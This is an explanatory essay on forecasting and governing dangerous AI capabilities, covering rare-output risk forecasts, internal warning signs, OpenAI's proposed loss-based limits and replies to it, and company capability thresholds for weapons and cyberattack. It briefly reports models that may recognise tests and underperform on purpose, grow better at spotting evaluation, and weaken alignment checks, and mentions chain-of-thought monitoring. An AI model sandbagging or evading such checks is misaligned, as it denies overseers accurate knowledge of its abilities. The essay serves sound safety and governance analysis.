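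Suppose the worst query in 100 produces harmful output once in 10,000 responses (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 100 (10⁻²). If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will produce harmful output one time in 10, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in three. Jones and colleagues fit a trend of this kind to the ten most dangerous queries in the test, using extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample.

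In a test on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across tests of this kind, it underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

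Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harmful output, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will, even though no single query looks dangerous.

The forecasts assume that people will use the model in the same way after release as in the test. Attackers can change their approach when one fails, which Jones and colleagues did not test. They checked forecasts up to a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries. Their method also applies only to an existing model, so developers can use it before release to anticipate behaviours that the test missed, but not to predict what the next model will be able to do.

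### Warning signs inside the network

A developer can also look for the parts of a network that an ability depends on. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on an earlier head that tracks the previous token. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used the formation of this earlier head as an alarm.

Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. The alarm came before the ability in every run, typically by 975 steps, or about 15 percent of training. Runs with an earlier alarm almost always learned the ability earlier. Training loss predicted this order equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

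Howe then fixed a rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on ten new runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data. The rule was right all ten times, and nine times out of ten in a second blind test on a different artificial language.

To check for false alarms, Howe trained 18 models that could not learn the ability, for example because the text had no repetition or the network had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of them, although with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15 percent. The forecasting task was also fairly easy. In all 30 original runs, the model learned the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so guessing step 6,500 every time would never have been off by more than 900 steps.

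Howe next designed a language to make the alarm fail. In this language, looking at the previous token is useful even without repetition. The alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could not form. A stricter alarm, which also required a slight improvement in copying, produced no false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the ability, and would have made the original rule wrong. A new rule, that the ability appears at about 1.19 times the training step at which the alarm goes off, was right in all five further blind runs.

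The models in these experiments had only two layers, and Howe trained them on a single consumer graphics card. Checkpoints of larger public models, with up to about a billion parameters, show the same order of events. But these checkpoints can't be used to test run-by-run forecasts, because each training setup was run only once.

Researchers already understood how induction heads form. The main obstacle at the frontier is that nobody has a comparable account of how a model learns to write exploits. Frontier developers also lack a set of large models that cannot learn the capability, which they would need to measure false alarms. Even with both, they would have to recheck the alarm whenever they made a major change to their training method.

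### Human forecasters

Human forecasters can combine evidence from many sources, but their record is mixed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world politics, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

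Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did but still underestimated it by a wide margin. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent at the end of 2026. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off, with a median estimate of about 2054 for such a result.

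He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly return to the slower trend. He also thought of gains in percentage points, so if a score had risen from 2 to 4 percent, he expected the same rate of progress to take it from 10 to 12. If he had treated the first gain as a doubling, he would have expected a rise from 10 to 20.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favourable picture. It covers a survey of 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals, conducted around the start of 2025. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of that year with the actual results.

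| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |

Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. Todd later predicted a lower score for a date one year further on, even though the information needed for a better forecast was available. But half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which may have helped them in a year of rapid progress, and they might do worse in a slower one.

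The forecasters were less accurate on some questions about danger. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI thinks they erred mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. They did expect OpenAI to raise its cybersecurity rating, although they underestimated how well models would score on the Cybench benchmark.

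### Unnamed tasks and reinforcement learning

All of these forecasts require someone to name the capability in advance, and the technical methods also require a measurable sign of it in existing models. For the Firefox exploits written by Claude Mythos Preview, that sign was the two exploits Opus 4.6 had already produced. Researchers could have reliably estimated Opus 4.6's success rate by running enough attempts, but this would have given them only one point on a curve. To make a forecast, they would have needed results from several earlier models trained in a similar way, and a reason to think the next model would follow the same trend.

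That second condition is especially hard to meet in the RL stage. Hu and colleagues derived their formula from the scaling law for pretraining loss, and Snell and colleagues used that loss to measure a model's progress. But RL can greatly improve a model's performance without further pretraining, as o3-mini's mathematics score showed.

Repeated sampling may still help. If RL at the frontier mostly makes existing skills more reliable, as Yue and colleagues' results suggest for smaller models, a success rate of 1 in 10,000 before RL could be an early warning. A developer would still need to know how much RL it would take to make the skill reliable, and none of these methods predicts that.

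## Pretraining loss as a gauge of dangerous progress

A developer can forecast loss without first deciding which capabilities to look for. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had called on companies in September to slow AI development together. As KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out, nobody had settled how to measure the pace, and Pachocki's essay offers an answer.

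### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space by using short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The average code length in bits per token is therefore the loss L, measured in nats, divided by ln 2.

OpenAI measured its base models on a fixed set of its own source code, which it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the essay's main figures. The table's last two columns convert these figures into bits and into the typical probability (the geometric mean, e^−L) that a model gave to the correct token.

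| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major change | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.98 to 1.01 | 50 to 51% |

According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026), Pachocki writes that transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge when pretraining loss fell below about 0.8.

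The differences in loss look small because they are averages per token. When loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability of the correct token rises from 40 to 47 percent. But the probability of a whole 100-token passage increases by a factor of e^(0.15 × 100), which is more than three million. Models seldom have to reproduce an exact passage, but small improvements compound in a similar way over long tasks.

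### The proposed limits

Pachocki thinks better compression is the main way surprising new capabilities arise. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70. He says "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and acknowledges that current tests may not cover them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Over the same range, he also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained.

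He therefore wants developers to agree, before anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge a company's arguments that they are safe. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

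Loss has three advantages for this purpose. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also does not depend on elicitation, since a base model's loss on a given text is the same however well the tester writes prompts. Finally, it captures improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss to compute because much of recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

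### The faster fall since early 2026

OpenAI's figures also suggested that progress in pretraining had sped up sharply. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days after the essay appeared. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, plotted loss against release date for the 13 models and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left a newer internal model out of the fit. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

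At the faster pace, a developer would reach any limit much sooner. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one.

The ratio is high partly because loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. At 0.022 a year, it falls by less than 0.09 in four years, about as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those three years, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining.

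Several things could have caused the faster fall.

In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph. gw estimates that OpenAI then had five or six months before GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for one or more larger runs on computing power it had not yet used.

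OpenAI may have used more compute, which lowers the loss along an existing scaling law, or it may have found better methods, which change the curve. A graph of loss over time does not show which happened, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the new models lay on the old curve, the extra compute would be enough to explain the fall in loss.

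**Help from AI.** OpenAI's models may have sped up the research behind their successors. If so, the break would be an early sign of the feedback loop that leads to an intelligence explosion. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to them, which suggests he expects the largest effect to come later.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes partly from how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Recent models have also trained more heavily on code, which could improve their scores on a code dataset more than it improves their general ability. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and its figures may not correct for this. If the newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the figures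 would hide some of the progress made around 2024 and exaggerate the later acceleration. But a change made in 2024 can't explain why loss has fallen so steeply since February 2026.

Delayed work could explain the fall in loss without anything unusual having happened, and it fits the dates, although this explanation relies on a company president's remarks and outsiders' estimates of how long training runs take. If it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has cleared its backlog. If loss kept falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, delayed work would be a much less convincing explanation and help from AI a more convincing one. A graph of loss against compute would help less with this question, because it would show that methods had improved but not whether people or AI systems had improved them.

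### Why other measures show no break

If loss tracks general capability, a sevenfold acceleration should show up in other measures too. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, nor the METR Capability Index shows a break in early 2026.

A difference in scale would not explain this. Suppose that a model's score on an index depended only on its loss, through some smooth curve f. The score would then change over time at the rate

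f′(L) × dL/dt

If the score depended only on the loss L, through some function f, it would change at a rate of f′(L) times the rate of change of L. When the loss suddenly starts falling seven times as fast, L itself has not yet changed, so f′(L) is the same just before and just after. The score would therefore have to speed up sevenfold too, whatever the shape of f. It didn't, so either the score also depends on other things or one of the measurements is wrong.

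METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed one such factor in a note on 5 December. Techkoll reports that they think models also differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens. A reasoning model can get much better at using the tokens it writes before it answers while its base model, and therefore its loss, barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so this skill raises their scores. The balance between the two factors has varied among OpenAI's models. If most of the gains in 2024 and 2025 came from better use of output tokens, and more of the gains in 2026 came from better prediction, the total could have kept rising steadily.

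The note presents a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports, but earlier data support it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and companies turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. In 2026, the loss began to fall faster without a matching acceleration in the index.

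An index that follows whichever model is best can also hide changes at a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, separates the ECI results by developer. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Many people attribute the second speedup, which METR has also reported, to AI coding agents. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was simply getting the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten a year or so earlier. Because Anthropic now leads the index, a change of pace at OpenAI might not show in the overall trend.

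### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees about the aim, which for him is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

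According to Techkoll, METR looked at the two curves and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This somewhat supports the idea that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, since a company without a backlog should show a smaller change in trend. But a backlog at OpenAI doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss would start falling faster at all.

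Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and other measures but hardly changed the loss. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are ECI scores, as the scale suggests, the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 16.6 points a year. Pachocki's essay acknowledges part of the problem by noting that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

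A limit could also change what companies do, and Lorica reports two of Anthropic's concerns about this. Companies that could not improve their pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which poses its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train models, so loss might drop very quickly once the limit was lifted. If gw is right about OpenAI, something like this has already happened by accident, when two years of unused research led to an unusually steep fall in loss.

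### How much progress continues at a fixed loss

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit on loss would leave uncontrolled. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model and fitted the formula

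ECI = a − bL + 6.9t

where L is the loss, t is the release date in years, and a and b are constants. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the scores. For two models with the same loss, one released a year later would be expected to score 6.9 points higher (with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress, 52 percent, would have continued at a fixed loss.

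On these figures, models would still improve by nearly 14 points over two years under a limit, about as much as the best open models normally gain in one year. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but that it might still be worthwhile.

Nineteen models over 18 months are a small sample, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, for which it could be too low. Every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the figure excludes the kind of gain that separated o3 from GPT-4o, and it would exclude a gain of that size from another invention. A real limit on pretraining would also lead companies to move staff and chips to reinforcement learning. However, as Raschka points out, later training builds on what a model learned in pretraining. The gains from it might therefore shrink if the base model stopped improving.

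### Comparing loss between developers

A common limit on loss per token wouldn't work, because the measure isn't comparable across companies. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token.

Suppose one company's software splits a file into 1,000 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, or 800 for the whole file. A second company's software splits the same file into 1,250 tokens, and its model also has a total loss of 800, which is 0.64 per token. The second model would be past Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 and the first would be well short of it, although they predict the file equally well.

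The remedy is to divide the total by something that doesn't depend on the software, such as the number of characters:

loss per character = loss per token × tokens ÷ characters

Ivanov made such a correction before comparing his models. But companies must also test on the same text for their results to be comparable. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code and Anthropic's from other data, so METR warns against comparing the two curves directly. If OpenAI shared its dataset, the code could end up in other companies' training data and stop being a fair test. An outside body could keep a secret test set and run it on every company's base models.

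The choice of text may matter less than Ord feared. Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results were closely related, and his main finding hardly changed with the choice of text. Results from single datasets agreed less consistently, which is a reason to use several. His result comes from open models, so it does not rule out an artefact in OpenAI's own series.

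Companies could also manipulate the figure. Ivanov imagines a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives probability zero to any token containing it. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's loss on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. An inspector would notice this trick, but a company might find subtler ways to make a base model look less capable than it is.

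Mowshowitz suggests that companies begin by publishing the trend for their own models, without comparing it with other companies' trends. This would avoid most of these problems and still reveal a sudden acceleration, but it would not be enough for setting a limit common to all companies.

### From a level of loss to a list of capabilities

Even if loss figures were perfectly comparable, a developer could not tell from them what a model can do. Yudkowsky made this point when he remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's own list supports Yudkowsky's point. OpenAI matched a loss of 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics only after seeing the results, and Pachocki does not claim to know which capabilities will appear at 0.70.

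Researchers can work out part of the relationship between pretraining loss and capabilities within one training recipe, as Du and colleagues and Snell and colleagues did. But both teams chose their benchmarks in advance, and their models had not gone through reinforcement learning on the scale that frontier developers now use.

The best answer to Yudkowsky is that developers can set a limit on loss without knowing how loss relates to capabilities. If they can't predict what a model with lower loss will be able to do, they have reason to stop at a level they have studied and improve their monitoring before going further. A limit at 0.70 would mean only that models beyond it are outside previous experience. Pachocki's admission that he can't name the next capabilities therefore supports having a limit.

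That answer works only if dangerous capabilities mostly appear when loss falls. The mathematics and cybersecurity results of 2026 fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for it, because the models also had more reinforcement learning than their predecessors and more computing time per problem. To separate these causes, a developer could give the same reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses and compare what they can do afterwards. OpenAI's published figures include no such comparison.

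The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is evidence against the pattern, because a major change in capability came with almost no change in loss. A model that had not reached the limit could therefore still have crossed a capability threshold through later training, and its developer would have to test it just as carefully for dangerous capabilities.

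## What a capability threshold is and what would show that it has been crossed

A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that a developer names in advance and tests each model for. A limit on pretraining loss would instead stop a developer when its models went beyond its past experience, whatever those models could do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set their thresholds in safety frameworks, public documents that describe how each company looks for dangerous abilities and which safeguards it applies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these frameworks have also become a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

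### From a feared harm to a decision

A capability threshold connects something a developer wants to prevent with something it can measure. For example, a developer may worry that people with little training will use a model to make a biological weapon.

| Part of the threshold | Example |
|---|---|
| Feared harm | An attack with a pathogen kills a very large number of people |
| Dangerous level of capability | The model significantly helps someone with basic scientific training make and release the pathogen |
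| Measurable stand-in | The marks that experts give to novices' written plans |
| Score that triggers action | Plans made with the model get three times the marks of plans made without it |
| Decision | The company adds safeguards before releasing the model |

Developers can make errors at every step. They have to imagine how an attack would happen in order to choose the harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need, so a path that nobody foresees gets no threshold.

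Deciding what level of capability is dangerous requires a theory of what stops attackers now. A model that answers questions well could be dangerous if novices fail mainly because they don't know what to do, but it adds much less if they fail because handling a pathogen takes practice or because they can't buy the materials. The level also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Google counts the harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A model could therefore cross both companies' thresholds even if it adds nothing to what rival models already offer.

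A proxy test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A plan may score well even though its author could never carry it out in a laboratory, which overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a volunteer may have two days for a task on which a real attacker could spend months, and the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do.

Choosing the triggering score requires a judgement about how marks relate to attacks. If marks triple, there might still be almost no successful attacks, because every plan fails at the same difficult laboratory step. Successful attacks might instead increase far more than threefold, if the model helps a little with each of a long series of steps.

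Finally, someone has to act on the result. Google's reviewers may consider whether another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because Google's own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for one company, but if every company used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

### Definitions for biological weapons and cyberattack

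Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google's is version 3.1, from 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reached its second version in April 2025. The table paraphrases the thresholds in all three.

| Company | Biological and similar weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **Known weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. **New weapons:** replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop one | No threshold |
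| OpenAI | **High:** could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by helping a novice create a known threat. **Critical:** could open up unprecedented new routes | **High:** could amplify existing routes to severe harm. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
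| Google | **Tracked:** helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. **Critical:** helps them enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | **Critical:** helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly define their thresholds by whom the model helps and with what. Google uses the consequences, which are closer to what people care about but harder to test. To estimate expected harm, Google has to judge how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, as well as what the model can do. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack is the closest to a test, although the terms "many" and "well-defended" are open to interpretation.

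Anthropic gives the most detail on new weapons. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, work that perhaps hundreds of specialists in the world could otherwise do, and consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Its policy has no threshold for cyberattack, even though the company limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. A company can evidently act on a danger without having set a threshold for it, but outsiders then have no prior commitment to hold it to.

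All three companies have revised their frameworks, and Anthropic has changed its framework the most. Its first policy, in 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, explaining that they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Instead, it required itself to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

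In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. It won't commit to following the recommendations alone, because it argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For known weapons, it plans to keep or improve its existing protections, including programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. In May it redefined the threshold for new weapons.

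OpenAI simplified its framework to the two levels in the table. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and made nuclear and radiological risks a subject for research. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels in September 2025. In April 2026 it added the tracked level, which covers harm that is significant but less than severe. A model can reach this level before a critical one, so Google now has to make findings about weaker models too.

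### Above, below or undetermined

A test can show that a model is above a threshold, show that it is below, or be inconclusive. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if at least 30 percent of novices who use it can complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon. The developer tests the model with 40 novice volunteers. The table gives three possible results with their 95 percent Wilson confidence intervals.

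| Volunteers who succeed | Success rate | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 3 to 20% | Below the threshold |
| 10 of 40 | 25% | 14 to 40% | Undetermined |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 35 to 65% | Above the threshold |

In the middle row, the observed rate is under 30 percent, but the true rate could easily be above it. With 400 volunteers and the same 25 percent success rate, the interval would shrink to between 21 and 29.5 percent, just enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold. That trial would need ten times as many people as the smaller one, which is easily large enough to classify a much weaker or much stronger model. The interval also accounts only for chance in who took part, not for the possibility that the laboratory task is a poor stand-in or that 30 percent is the wrong cutoff.

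As models improve, more of them are likely to fall into the undetermined group, because the simple tests are conclusive only for weak models. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses will not help anyone make one, so a low score on such questions nearly rules out the danger. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because novices may lack something other than this knowledge. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the questions no longer help with the decision, and the developer needs a test that resembles the real task.

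Those tests are slow or unsafe. RAND published its results on attack planning almost a year after GPT-4's release, and the teams in its study only wrote plans. A test of the complete task would require someone to make a biological weapon. Real attacks would provide evidence only after people had died. A period without attacks also proves little, because few people attempt one and safeguards may have stopped some of those who did.

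Cyberattack capability is easier to test, because a researcher can let a model attack a copy of real software on an isolated computer. Carlini and colleagues did this with Mythos Preview, which wrote 181 working Firefox exploits. Showing that a model could break into many well-defended critical systems is harder, because nobody can safely test an attack on a working hospital or power grid, and a copy may lack the staff who would notice an intruder.

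Anthropic has reported this difficulty with another of its thresholds, for models that automate AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". In its July policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

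When the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether the model gets safeguards. If a company must add safeguards only once it has shown that a model is above the threshold, a model with inconclusive evidence gets none. Anthropic's rule of October 2024 instead required safeguards unless the company had shown that the model was below the threshold, so the same model would get them. OpenAI's framework is less definite. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework specifies too little about the required level of assurance to be much of a commitment.

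Google uses an earlier line, which it calls an alert threshold, to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off the alert, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level, the response may be to raise the alert threshold. That makes sense when the threshold was set too low, but it means that an alert does not commit Google to any particular safeguard.

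### How the companies decided

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, the stronger set it had reserved for models that could significantly help novices make weapons. It had ruled out that earlier models were above this threshold. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was above it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing, counts more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4. They included questions about weapons, long virology tasks, attempts to get around DNA order screening, and probing by outside experts. One was a controlled trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, participants who had Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as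 high as those who had only the internet.

That is a large effect on a written plan, so it is hard to defend a claim that the model gave no useful help. The effect is much weaker evidence that a novice could carry the plan out. But even without proof that anyone could, the rule then in force required Anthropic to have a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold, and it no longer had one.

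Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who might steal the model. It argued that a biological attack was more likely to involve many users getting round the model's restrictions than one employee stealing it. The argument is plausible, but the timing shows that a company under pressure to release a model can change what a threshold requires as well as how it judges the evidence.

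OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI defined the threshold as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it described the decision as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. In June, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

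The announcement therefore gives little basis for deciding whether ChatGPT agent was dangerous. It also makes the forecasting record harder to interpret. Most of the forecasters Epoch AI surveyed did not expect OpenAI to raise its rating in 2025, but they were predicting a company's decision, which depends on how cautious the company is as well as on its models.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had Critical capability in cyberattack, the highest level OpenAI defines. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High. The announcement gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra nearly met the definition of Critical or had merely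 passed every test that could have shown it to be below that level.

The response was more disruptive than for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of its use as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. These measures applied to a model still in development, so they could slow research more than adding a filter to a product would.

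Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document. Google announced its approach to the next generation in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026. The evidence is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the model separately against the tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and against the critical level for cyberattack.

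The report covers outside testing in both areas. For the weapons assessment, it also discusses whether the model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which would undermine any finding that it was below a threshold. A separate part covers whether Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards apply to the dangerous requests and how well they resist attempts to get round them. Under Google's framework, good safeguards can justify releasing a model that has reached a critical level. They can also make an uncertain finding about capability matter less, if Google has tested them against people as determined as real attackers.

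### Whether a vague line can be crossed

Some of this uncertainty would remain even with unlimited testing. A developer that knew exactly how much a model improved every novice's chance of making a weapon would still have to decide whether the improvement was "significant", whether the novices' training was "basic" and whether the potential damage was "catastrophic". Each of these words clearly applies in some cases and clearly doesn't in others, with a wide range in between. If capability rises gradually across checkpoints, no single checkpoint will be the first to give significant help, so on this view it is a mistake to ask when a model crossed the threshold.

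Anthropic's experience partly supports the objection. The company found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to the news summary *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. It has reworded them repeatedly. Between February and July 2026, it twice reworded the threshold on automated AI research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

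Developers can still act on a vague threshold. Drivers can't identify the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous, but they can slow down well before they reach it. In *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for applying stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without waiting for a "smoking gun". He argued that if the company might need those protections soon, it already needed them.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Let C be the cost of applying the safeguards, H the harm they would prevent if the model is dangerous, and p the probability that it is. Applying them is worthwhile when

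p × H > C, or p > C/H

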